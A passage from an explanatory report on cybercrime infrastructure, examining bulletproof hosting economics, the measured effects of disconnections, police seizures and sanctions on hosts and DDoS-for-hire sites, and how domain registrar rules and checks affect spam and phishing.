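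Some of the loss came from the operators' other business. They ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile never paid its bills and ended up owing $399,123. If it had paid, MaxiDed's overall profit would have been about $680,000. But MaxiDed lost $491,000 across 2017 and 2018, which is more than the entire debt, so the unpaid bills can't explain all of that loss.

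DepFile made about $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers for DepFile than as a business.

The researchers conclude that raising costs might work better than removing suppliers one at a time. Based on the accounts, MaxiDed's entire profit would have disappeared if merchants and upstream providers had charged it 9% more over the seven years and it had not raised its own prices. A refusal by one provider would have cost almost nothing by comparison, because the merchants had substitutes. If costs rose for all the providers at once, the merchants could not switch to a cheaper one.

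Two things count against this argument. MaxiDed could have passed a higher cost on to its customers, some of whom were already paying more than three times the ordinary price for permission to forge addresses. The database can't show how many would have left if prices had risen. The owners also kept the marketplace open through more than a year of losses, presumably because DepFile earned $1.2 million in 2017 alone. A host without that extra income would be easier to push out of business.

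Enough removals can also raise costs. If upstream providers had ended every lease in the riskiest group halfway through, customers would have paid twice as much for each day of use. MaxiDed advertised openly on the web, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest that a believable threat of prosecution would have raised its costs by forcing it to work in secret. They left the question of how to raise costs to later research.

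### What one company's records can show

The records are unusually good evidence for how MaxiDed worked. Police had been tapping its customer-management server for over two years, and the seized data matched what they had intercepted. For more than 50 servers, the researchers found that the recorded cost matched the upstream provider's prices. The records don't show how profitable other bulletproof hosts are, or even how much MaxiDed's merchants kept after paying for their servers.

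Some hosts charged much more and helped customers stay online after being blocklisted. Alrwais and colleagues found that a VPS for running a botnet cost $250 a month on average, and one seller quoted $650 for a physical server with protection against Spamhaus. In three of their purchases, the seller moved them to new addresses after the old ones appeared on a blocklist. MaxiDed's customers generally had to move themselves or pay extra. Noroozian and colleagues proposed calling companies like MaxiDed "agile abuse enablers" instead of "bulletproof" because they mainly sold permission for abuse. Their evidence of thin margins applies to this cheaper product, and a host that charges $650 for resilience may be better able to absorb costs.

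Not all later hosts copied MaxiDed. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) describes the hosts that Spamhaus was tracking in November 2025, most of which divided the business among separate companies. In one example, a disposable American shell company fronted for a host that kept its servers in another company's Dutch data centre. The host bought its internet connection through the data centre's operator and leased its IP addresses from several brokers. Each company could refer an investigator to the next. Police also took a risk in asking these companies for information, because some passed the requests on to the people running the host.

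According to Arnold, hosts that ran everything themselves were in decline, partly because a building is slow and expensive to move. Those that remained were mostly in places where police action was less effective, especially Russia.

Address brokers, which rent out blocks of internet addresses, have made resale easier. If a broker takes a block back, the host rents another and reassigns its customers. Some brokers also fail to keep the registry up to date, so the records may not show that a broker was involved. This makes bad blocks harder to find, as MaxiDed's merchants did. Not every host treats its addresses as disposable. In August 2025 an American bulletproof host bought blocks it had previously rented.

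Other researchers look for traces that survive a change of address. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a search for groups of at least ten Windows machines with the same computer name in one small block of addresses. The search looked for names already common at known bulletproof hosts. One name appeared on 2,531 machines, and 2,162 of them also handled network connections identically, which suggests a shared master installation like the one behind RedVDS.

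Censys also measured how long attacks continued from different kinds of network over 80 days. At 39 networks widely regarded as bulletproof, half of the malicious activity had stopped after 43 days. This took 10 days on rented cloud servers and 6 on home internet connections. The comparison is partly circular, since a network gets a bulletproof reputation by letting abuse continue. Many cloud customers also shut down their own servers once they have finished. Still, the gap may explain why some attackers would pay more for a traditional bulletproof host than for an ordinary server.

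*A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, is the newest account of the market. It examines the fast-flux service of a veteran seller known as yalishanda, who put 2,240 customer domains behind 179 addresses that he rented from 19 hosting companies. An alleged former reseller of his later opened a similar service, which charged $80 for one domain and advertised better uptime at the same price as its rivals. Sellers evidently still compete on price, but Intel 471 had no financial records like MaxiDed's, so it is unknown whether margins are still thin.

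Spamhaus is trying to make this business more expensive for the brokers by listing the networks of brokers and carriers that repeatedly serve bulletproof hosts. It claims that even the most stubborn eventually tighten their checks. Arnold agrees that some brokers have improved, but reports that addresses are still affordable and easy to get.

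## What happened when networks, police and sanctions cut bulletproof hosts off?

Network operators have also tried to shut down particular bulletproof hosts by disconnecting them, police by seizing their servers or domain names, and governments by making it illegal to do business with them. In a few cases, researchers counted attacks before and after, so it is possible to compare how quickly the host recovered with how quickly the attacks did.

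### McColo loses its connection

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California, but Spamhaus traced the people who controlled it to Moscow. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that its customers hosted fake pharmacies, child sexual abuse images and botnet controllers. Complaints had achieved nothing, but McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, both cut it off on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

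Spam fell worldwide at once because six major botnets had lost their control servers. The hacked computers were still infected but received no commands. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* reported that the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 of them trying and failing to reach their control servers.

Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* attributes the low figures to people counting only the spam that got past blocklists, which already stopped most botnet spam at the mail server. Spamhaus counted every attempted delivery and found a drop of about 60%.

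Clayton studied seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Messages to nonexistent addresses, which had reached 900,000 on some days, fell to about 50,000 a day. Ordinary email hardly changed, so a general dip in traffic can't explain the drop in spam. His records end thirteen days after the disconnection, so the evidence on recovery comes from companies that filter email.

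McColo itself was back online within four days. On 15 November it bought a connection to the Swedish network operator Telia through a reseller, Giglinx. The botnets started sending spam again, and Telia cancelled the connection after a few hours. The infected machines had evidently kept looking for their controllers at McColo's addresses. Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect many more computers with new malware that looked elsewhere. The German email company eleven saw a surge in viruses that peaked in December, when they sometimes made up a tenth of all email. This fits Spamhaus's prediction, although eleven could not see who had sent them.

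Spam began to rise again after two weeks. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that it had doubled from its low point but was still at about 40% of its September level. Companies disagreed about when it had fully recovered. Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009) gives the first week of February, about twelve weeks after the disconnection. MessageLabs, a filtering company owned by Symantec, also said February. Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) cites Google data that put the recovery in the second half of March, about eighteen weeks after the disconnection.

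The spammers may have suffered some lasting harm even though spam volume recovered. Amanda Kleha, a Google employee, suggested that they were building sturdier botnets that sent less, or were running their botnets below capacity for fear of exposing another host, according to eWeek. But they had also shown that they could change hosts. Many of McColo's control servers had come from Intercage, an American host that had gone offline a month earlier. Within days of McColo's disconnection, Spamhaus saw some of the controllers moving to Russia, where American reporters and network operators had less influence.

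### German police seize a bunker

A disconnected host still has its machines and can look for another connection, but police can take the machines. In September 2019, 600 armed German officers seized CyberBunker 2.0, which had operated from a decommissioned NATO bunker since 2013. It offered to host anything except child sexual abuse material and terrorism-related content, and to keep servers online "no matter what". Prosecutors accused it of hosting Flugsvamp, a market that allegedly handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade.

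Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld's *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) reconstructed what the host had been doing. Weekly copies of the domain name records from 2016 to 2019 contained 1,159 domains that pointed to its addresses. Archived copies survived for 468 of the websites. Of these, 152 were blogs filled with automatically generated text, 112 were parked pages with no real content, and only 33 sold drugs. The more serious activity appeared in traffic samples that a large internet provider and an exchange point (where networks connect to each other) recorded over six weeks that summer. Machines in the bunker had scanned the equivalent of more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses for routers with a particular weakness. They had also sent unusually small packets to about 400 such blocks, which may indicate botnet control.

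Three upstream networks connected the bunker to the internet. Hosts that attract many complaints often keep changing upstream providers, but the researchers found no changes in the routing records from June 2013 to the raid. CyberBunker had therefore stayed connected for six years without having to replace a provider, although Spamhaus had listed its network.

The traffic samples end in July 2019, two months before the raid, so the study cannot show how the raid affected the drug markets and botnets in the bunker. The police obtained the servers, and a later analysis of the seized address space confirmed that control servers for several botnets had run there. The study did not measure how many of these customers resumed elsewhere, or when.

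### How fast DDoS-for-hire sites came back

The best measurement of a police seizure's effect comes from a related market, booters, which are websites that carry out DDoS attacks for customers from a few dollars a month. Many customers are young, and some use booters to knock opponents off online games or disrupt school exams. Booters are easier to study than bulletproof hosts because they have to tell customers where to find their sites, and most publish a running total of their attacks.

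On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, who wrote *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), worked with the police before the first seizures, monitoring active booters every week and helping to rank them. The seized domains sent visitors to a warning page that the researchers ran, which let the researchers see who was still trying to reach the booters.

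The study has no control group because police could not randomly choose which countries or customers would lose their booters. Vu and colleagues used two years of weekly attack counts from four sources. Two are networks of decoy servers that record when attackers try to bounce traffic off them at a victim, a technique that booters favour. The third is Netscout, a company that receives alerts from its customers about attacks on their networks, and the fourth is the booters' own attack totals. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, given the long-term trend and the time of year, and tested whether the weeks after a seizure had fewer than expected.

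The percentages below are conversions of the model's coefficients. The last column applies the same test to Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

| Source | Change after December 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | No significant change |
| Netscout, attacks using UDP | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, attacks using TCP | No significant change | −20% |
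| Booters' own totals | −13% | No significant change |

(UDP and TCP are two basic ways of sending data over the internet. The bounced attacks use UDP.)

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20% to 40% overall. Attacks fell significantly in all four sources in December 2022, and the drop was in the kind that booters sell, which suggests that the seizures had an effect. But DDoS attacks often decline around Christmas, and in the Hopscotch and Netscout data they fell about as much a year earlier without any police action. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the combined effect of the seizures and the season. Attacks returned to their previous level within six weeks, and the May seizures had no significant effect in any of the sources.

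Many of the sellers had returned much sooner. After the first seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never came back, but the other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours. Most of those took a new domain that closely resembled the old one. All 11 booters seized in the second round came back, with a median of 42 hours. The nine seized both times had become quicker at setting up, and half of them had a new domain working within about an hour of registering it.

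Customers were slower to return. The replacement domains attracted roughly 5,000 visits a day, 80% to 90% fewer than the seized ones had received. Attacks recovered anyway, so not all customers had given up. Two booters that claimed more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds, and new small ones appeared. Vu and colleagues worked with the police, which might have inclined them to report success, but they concluded that the market is "fairly resilient."

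Other researchers found a similar pattern after an earlier operation, in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at an exchange point and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly resumed under a new domain. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) estimated that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. The exact duration is uncertain, because some members of the same team later wrote in *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, that recovery took about six weeks.

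### What a sanctions listing requires

Police can seize little from a host whose servers, owners and bank accounts are in Russia. Western governments have increasingly sanctioned such hosts, which restricts what everyone else may do with them.

On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza had served ransomware gangs, sellers of password-stealing malware and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's three main owners over BlackSprut.

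Once OFAC lists a person or company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and report it to OFAC. They may not provide funds, goods or services to the listed party, or receive any from it, unless they have a licence or an exemption. The ban also covers transactions that only pass through the United States. Banks must freeze accounts and refuse payments, including many dollar transfers between foreigners. American upstream providers must stop selling servers or connections to a listed host. OFAC can impose civil fines even on a company that did not know whom it was dealing with.

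Treasury's notice does not mention the registries that hand out internet addresses and network numbers. Its ban covers services as well as money, so an American registry would presumably need a licence to serve a listed company. But RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and Russia, is Dutch and has to follow EU sanctions rather than American ones. Foreign companies can still sell to a listed host, as long as they do not cause an American to break the rules or help the host evade them, though they may risk being listed themselves.

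The listing also covers any company in which listed people together own at least 50%, even if OFAC has not named it, so Aeza's owners could not escape the sanctions by opening a new company in their own names.

### Aeza moves to a new company

Hypercore, a British company, received a new network number on 10 July 2025, nine days after the listing. On 20 July Silent Push, a company that sells data on attackers' infrastructure, detected blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to Hypercore's network, which already held more than 2,100 addresses. The figures come from a press item promoting Silent Push's product, but the item cited public routing data that showed both networks announcing the same block. Aeza's customers may have noticed very little, because the addresses had not changed.

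The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, about four months after Silent Push reported the move. They called Hypercore a front for Aeza. They also listed Aeza's new director and a man they accused of setting up new companies and payment methods after the first sanctions, as Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025) reports. Two of the front companies were in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to Gridinsoft's *Media Land Sanctioned*. Aeza therefore had to set up a British company, a foreign network and other ways to be paid, which it did within weeks.

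The main targets that day were Media Land, another host in St Petersburg, and its sister company ML.Cloud. Australia also took part. Media Land's director, Aleksandr Volosovik, is yalishanda, the fast-flux seller. He rented from so many hosting companies that he would probably still have had others if the American ones had refused him. Governments have not published figures on what happened to Media Land's servers or customers after the sanctions.

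The European Union added Media Land, Volosovik and ML.Cloud to its sanctions list in July 2026, in a joint package with the UK. Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026) describes it as the first time the two had imposed cyber sanctions simultaneously. European suppliers could therefore deal with Media Land for eight months longer than American, British or Australian ones, unless some other rule stopped them.

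### First VPN: seizure, then sanctions

On 13 July 2026 the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold VPN accounts and servers to ransomware gangs. European police, with help from the FBI, had taken down its website and other infrastructure in May. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* says that First VPN had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, promising to keep no logs and not to cooperate with the police.

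According to Treasury, its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, had already been buying infrastructure under invented names, including "Maksim Sorin", from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of the complaints about First VPN. A sanctions list alone will not stop a customer like this, because the seller has to know that Sorin is Rashevskyi. The threat of a fine does give American sellers more reason to find out.

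The May seizure probably damaged First VPN's reputation more than the listing did. According to razomua.media's *Ukrainian from Dnipro Sold Hackers Anonymity for Years*, investigators obtained its user database and identified 506 users with data from the security company Bitdefender. Customers had paid for a service without logs, yet police now had their details. They may have lost little money, since the ransomware group Anubis had paid First VPN only $715, according to the same report.

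Sanctions can also affect people they weren't aimed at. Soon after the July listing, the .me registry suspended t.me, the domain Telegram uses for links to groups and channels. The links stopped working for about a day, though the messaging service itself kept running. According to CybersecAsia, the registry said it had to comply with OFAC rules, and some observers suspected that a sanctioned person had used a t.me link, though nobody has publicly confirmed this. Suspending first and checking afterwards can look safer to a company because OFAC can fine it for a violation it didn't know it was committing.

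### Does displacement cost attackers anything?

Critics of takedowns argue that they only displace attackers. Silent Push claims in its 2025 white paper that takedowns lack permanence because criminals on bulletproof hosts often re-establish their services within hours. It also says that attackers have many alternatives. The company reports monitoring more than 200 bulletproof hosts, though it puts the figure at more than 80 elsewhere, so the size of the market depends on which companies count as bulletproof hosts.

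Supporters of these measures reply that even hosts that move successfully lose time, money and customers' trust. Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency said in the agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the sanctions on Media Land would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan, launch and profit from attacks. He did not measure the effect, but it can be measured in some of the earlier cases.

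| Action | Seller's return | Attacks' return to earlier level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McColo disconnected, November 2008 | Back on day four for a few hours; controllers moved elsewhere | About 12 to 18 weeks |
| 15 booter domains seized, December 2018 | At least one back quickly | About 6 to 10 weeks, perhaps longer |
| 48 booters seized, December 2022 | 25 back, median 19 hours; 23 never | At most about 6 weeks |
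| 11 booters seized, May 2023 | All back, median 42 hours | No significant fall |
| Aeza sanctioned, July 2025 | Addresses moving to a new company within 19 days | Not measured |

Sellers can return as quickly as Silent Push says, but attacks usually took much longer to recover. They did eventually return to their earlier level in every case where researchers measured a fall. A takedown of this kind seems to reduce attacks for weeks or months. That can be useful when defenders know in advance when they need protection. For example, police have timed booter seizures for just before Christmas because gamers usually launch more attacks over the holidays.

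Cutting off McColo probably had the longest effect because hundreds of thousands of infected machines were looking for controllers at addresses that no longer worked, and the gangs had to rebuild part of that network. The booter operators mostly lost a domain name, which they could replace for a few dollars. Aeza apparently kept even its addresses. How long an attacker stays down therefore depends less on how dramatic the action is than on how much the attacker has to rebuild, which is the second of the three tests of a chokepoint.

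The evidence is thinnest on how much money hosts lose when they are cut off. Aeza had to set up companies and payment channels in several countries, but no one has published what that cost. Bulletproof networks also have smaller problems because of their reputation. Silent Push found that they tend to control few IP addresses, and one host in its sample had a single connection to the rest of the internet and kept dropping offline. But all such hosts face these problems continuously, so they are little help in measuring the added effect of a particular takedown.

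The best evidence for takedowns concerns their effect on trust. Nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 never came back, and the rest lost most of their visitors. Vu and colleagues found that users of a large hacking forum were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. British police added to the mistrust by running fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered. But the loss of trust harmed individual sellers much more than the market, because customers who distrusted one booter could use another.

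Repeating seizures before attacks recover might help. The December 2022 result suggests that police would have had to strike again within about six weeks, but the second round came almost five months later. That round also hit only 11 booters, so its weak result does not prove that repetition fails. It does show that operators prepare. The share of seized domains with an American registration fell from 88% in the first round to 69% in the second, which put more of them beyond the easy reach of US police.

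Measures aimed at customers have sometimes had longer-lasting effects than seizures. In October 2016 the forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks worldwide fell for 13 weeks, according to Collier and colleagues. From December 2017 to June 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Those countries are the closest thing to a control group in any of these studies, though they could differ from Britain in other ways. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

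## Can domain registrars stop attackers?

When an attacker changes domain names, as the booter operators did, registrars can suspend the old name or refuse to sell the new one. Their contracts mostly deal with suspension. Checks before the sale have produced more striking results, but those results apply to the registries that introduced the checks, not to the internet as a whole.

### Who can switch a name off

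A domain name works only while it appears in the registry's master list for its ending, such as .com. A registrar can remove its customers' names from the list by setting a status called clientHold. The registry can remove any name under its ending, whichever registrar sold it, or point the name at its own server. Browsers, mail servers and malware stop finding the attacker's machine once any saved copies of its address expire. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* for the European Commission (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) recommends going first to the reseller, if there is one, then to the registrar and finally to the registry. It also recommends that the hosting company act, because a suspension leaves the attacker's server running.

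Registrars can be fast. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, timed how long phishing domains lasted after appearing on a blocklist. The average was 61 minutes, and the slowest suspension took nearly 18 hours. The researchers also reported 768 of the domains to the registrars themselves, which made no visible difference (the average was 70 minutes), perhaps because registrars already subscribe to the same blocklists. But they counted only names that somebody suspended within a month, so the averages leave out registrars that did nothing. One Estonian registrar, Trustname.com, took weeks to deal with names that impersonated banks and a tax agency, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. (ICANN is the non-profit organisation that accredits registrars and sets the contracts for generic endings such as .com.)

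Registries tend to act more slowly. Punktum dk, the Danish registry, contacts the holder of a suspicious name and asks for proof of identity, unless it has already approved the holder's proof. The holder has 30 days to reply, though the registry expects to cut this to ten or fewer. Courts are probably slowest of all, because somebody has to collect evidence and bring a case. In 2025 Punktum dk received two court orders about the same name, both requested by the police. It suspended the name because of the second order, in which the court specifically asked for suspension.

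### When attackers do without a name

Spammers and phishers need domain names because their links have to work when a victim clicks. They need many because blocklists quickly make each one useless. Nosyk and colleagues cite an industry count of 1.1 million domains that appeared on blocklists between May 2022 and April 2023. Criminals had registered about 725,000 of them.

Malware can work without a domain name if it contains its control server's IP address, as the botnets at McColo evidently did, but this makes the server harder to move.

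Phishers can also put their page on somebody else's domain. Bayer and colleagues estimated that in the second quarter of 2021, about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of malware domains belonged to legitimate owners whose websites had been hacked. Suspending a hacked domain takes an innocent business offline, so the hosting company or the site's owner has to remove the page. Other phishers use free services that give each customer a page under the provider's own domain. A registrar could remove that page only by suspending the provider's domain, which would take all its customers' pages offline. Bayer and colleagues found that phishers used these services heavily because they were free, but that the services were less suited to spam and botnet control.

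### China tightens its rules

Until late 2009, spammers bought large numbers of domain names ending in .cn. The Chinese registry, CNNIC, sold them for one yuan, about $0.15, and asked for little documentation. On 14 December 2009 it began requiring paper applications and checking them. According to Krebs on Security, a news site, applicants had to submit a business licence and an identity card, and private individuals could no longer register. The lowest price rose to about $10 around the same time.

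In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues studied what spammers did next. They collected the domains that appeared in three spam feeds from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. They also tracked the domains on a widely used blocklist.

Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. They registered a burst of names under Russia's .ru, which they had hardly used before, and by about mid-January were buying as many there as they once had under .cn. They still used .cn names in their spam for about six weeks, apparently because they had a stockpile that the new rules didn't affect, and then switched to .ru within a single week. The total volume of spam did not change.

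This is good evidence that the new rules caused the move. Registrations under .com, .net and .org stayed steady, so spammers' overall demand for names doesn't seem to have changed. The paperwork and the price changed together, so we can't separate their effects. Registrations also began to fall shortly before the announcement. Liu and colleagues suspect that some buyers had inside knowledge, but .cn may also have already been becoming less useful to spammers. Spamhaus wrote that month that many networks outside China had started blocking mail containing .cn links.

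Critics of registry-level checks say that buyers simply move to another ending, and in this case they did so within weeks. Liu and colleagues concluded that changing the price or rules of one ending does little to reduce spam. Raising the minimum price everywhere probably would slow spammers down, but everyone else who buys a name would pay more too. A second registry acting a few months later apparently wasn't enough either. Russia was due to introduce similar identity rules on 1 April 2010, according to Krebs on Security. Yet that August, a third of all the domains the security company M86 saw in spam still ended in .ru, as eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported. Russia may have enforced its rules weakly or late.

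The change protected .cn for a time, but ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists .cn among the most abused domain endings today, even though buyers still have to prove who they are. ICANN attributes this to how well each registry carries out its checks and to the broader context, and warns that attackers can use stolen documents.

### What happened when eNom started suspending names

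Liu and colleagues also studied suspension by a single registrar. Critics had accused eNom, one of the largest registrars, of ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010, eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that vets internet pharmacies, to identify the customers running these sites.

The researchers visited the sites advertised in spam over the next six weeks and found 14,286 .com names that led to online pharmacies. Of these, 1,223 belonged to eNom customers. By late January 2011 eNom had suspended 825 of them, or 67%. Another 57 had disappeared from the .com list for other reasons, 190 were still active, and customers had moved 151 to other registrars. One pharmacy programme, RX-Promotion, moved 100 names to the registrar Realtime over three days in October, probably to get them out of eNom's reach.

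The suspensions hurt the owners, who lost most of their names outright. But 47% of the pharmacy names at other registrars also vanished before they were due to expire, compared with 72% at eNom, so eNom would probably have lost many of them without the agreement. Most of the suspensions also came late, on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the names had appeared in spam. An earlier study of one large botnet had found that its spam domains lasted less than six days on average. In addition, 91% of the pharmacy names were registered at other registrars.

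### What phishers look for in a registrar

Malicious domain names are concentrated at a few registrars. Bayer and colleagues found that five registrars accounted for 48% of them in 2021. To try to explain this concentration, INFERMAL, which ICANN funded and first published in November 2024, measured 73 features of registrars and domain endings, including prices, payment methods, identity checks and speed of suspension.

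Nosyk and colleagues began with 108,000 domains from three phishing blocklists, listed between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked websites, they kept only domains less than 90 days old that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month. They had data on the seller for 14,474 of these, from 31 registrars. Nearly half had cost $2 or less. The researchers counted the phishing domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending, and estimated how the count varied with each feature when the others were held constant.

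| Feature of the seller | Difference in number of phishing names |
| --- | --- |
| Customers can open accounts or register names by program (an API) | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each extra dollar of discount | +49% |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Checks email or phone before the sale | −70% |
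| Accepts bank transfers | −74% |

The paper's abstract links the 49% to any one-dollar cut in fees, but in the results that figure applies to discounts, and the figure for the ordinary price is much smaller. Only 254 of the names came with free web hosting, so the percentage for hosting is based on few cases. Tools for searching for many names at once had no significant effect. The data show whether a registrar offered an API or bulk buying, but not whether a buyer used either.

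A more basic problem with reading the table as a list of causes is that none of the features measures how many names a registrar sells in total. A large registrar with an API may have more phishing customers because it has more customers. A second analysis addressed this by comparing the phishing names with about 15,400 legitimate ones, sampled according to registrars' market shares. The differences were far smaller. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by about 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by about 19%. Prices and payment methods did not distinguish the two groups.

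Phishing names were nevertheless cheaper on average, at $4.71 against $8.62 for legitimate ones, according to ICANN. The second analysis controls for differences between individual registrars and endings, so this gap may largely reflect which sellers phishers choose. ICANN warns that the percentages are correlations and don't prove that any one feature causes abuse. The restrictions were linked to less abuse in both analyses, which makes them the most believable deterrent in the study. However, the category combines identity checks with other rules, such as limiting an ending to one region or profession.

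The researchers also found that how quickly registrars suspended domain names made almost no difference to where phishers registered them. They think an hour online may be enough to collect useful passwords. This finding is hard to judge because the sample excluded names that stayed up for more than a month. Registrars that ignored every complaint, presumably the ones phishers would most prefer, could not appear in the data.

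Many registrars did not use simple checks. The researchers put names such as "facebook-login-page" in their shopping carts, and only two registrars refused them. Another registrar automatically suggested "facebook-login-page.company" for a website offering an official login page for Facebook users. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent an email to confirm the customer's address, but only six checked that a phone number worked.

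### Denmark asks buyers who they are

Denmark's registry tightened its identity checks in November 2017, mainly because of fake web shops. Danish buyers had to use NemID, the national digital identity, and staff assessed foreign buyers by risk. The registry closed the domains of people who could not or would not identify themselves. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that a study commissioned by DIFO found 475 suspected scam shops left in March 2018, and that about 50 remained after the checks on foreign buyers were tightened again.

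The registry made these closures itself, so there's little doubt that the checks removed those shops from .dk. But DIFO only compared .dk before and after the checks, without a similar domain ending as a control, and it did not follow the shopkeepers. Some may have continued to defraud Danes from a .com address.

More recent Danish figures suggest that sites can attract Danish visitors without a .dk name. Courts have ordered Danish telecom companies to block 3,578 domain names, mostly for copyright and trademark infringement or illegal gambling. Only seven of these end in .dk, while 1,009 end in .com, according to Punktum dk. There are no equivalent figures from before the checks, so these don't show that the checks made anyone switch to another ending.

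Abuse under .dk has remained rare. Punktum dk manages about 1.3 million names and contacted 953 holders in 2025 over suspected or confirmed abuse. It received 120 formal complaints and suspended 12 names, nine of them for false contact details. It says the abuse usually disappeared soon after it contacted the holder and the company running the website. Many of these holders may have been victims. Bayer and colleagues found that 42% of abused names in widely used endings, such as the European country codes, belonged to hacked websites, a kind of abuse that identity checks can't prevent.

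### What ICANN and the EU require

Before April 2024, ICANN's contracts required registrars to respond to abuse complaints but did not clearly specify what to do about them. Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 require a registrar with actionable evidence of abuse to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Registries of generic domain endings must also act, or pass the evidence to the registrar. The amendments set no deadline in hours for either. They cover phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these.

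ICANN (2024) reported that in the first two months, its enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 names and disable 328 phishing websites. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a blog post by the registrar NiceNIC, relays ICANN figures showing that by April 2026 ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, and that these dealt with over 25,000 names. That total is small compared with the 725,000 names that criminals registered in a single year, though registrars also suspend many names without ICANN's involvement.

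ICANN has rarely imposed formal penalties on registrars. In 2025 it sent them ten breach notices, two of them for failing to deal with abuse. In a January 2026 notice, it accused the Bulgarian registrar MainReg of being unwilling to investigate complaints and implied that more than half of MainReg's domain names were abusive (Murphy, 2026, *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says*).

ICANN terminated the registrar Trustname's accreditation on 11 September 2026, three months after the first of four formal notices. The median share of Trustname's domain names reported for phishing had risen from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August, even as the registrar introduced measures meant to reduce it. The share may have risen because attackers were moving to Trustname or because legitimate customers were leaving. The names can keep working after termination because ICANN transfers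 them to other registrars, which then have to find the malicious ones.

These duties begin only once someone has evidence of abuse. ICANN's contracts don't limit bulk registration, and registrars have 15 days after a sale to verify a customer's contact details, which is longer than many phishing campaigns need. A working group is considering whether a registrar that finds one malicious name should have to check the customer's others. It aims to publish a first report by February 2027, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the governments that advise ICANN. A second group, on API access for new customers, will start later. API access is the feature with the largest figure in INFERMAL, but any rules from this group would cover only generic endings, because country registries have no such contract with ICANN.

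European law also covers country-code domains such as .de. Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires registries and sellers of domain names to keep accurate data on each holder, including a name, email address and phone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. They must answer justified requests for the data, such as those from police, within 72 hours. Companies outside the EU that sell there must also comply. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law.

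Nosyk and colleagues read the directive as requiring sellers to verify at least one means of contact. An attacker can pass that check with a disposable mailbox, because the directive does not require a passport. Denmark asks for more from buyers it considers risky. Punktum dk's *Implementation of NIS2* explains that registrars can check identities themselves, subject to audit, or leave the checks to the registry. The wholesale registrar OpenSRS lists three possible outcomes for someone who registers a .dk name: immediate registration without any check, an email check, or a full check of data and identity. How well this works depends on whether the registry correctly identifies risky buyers, and a buyer it turns away can still register a name under an ending with looser rules.

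There were 1,591 domain endings in July 2024, and ICANN is preparing to add new generic ones from 2027. According to a commentary published by CircleID, the additions are likely to push prices down further.

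## Is payment the narrowest point?

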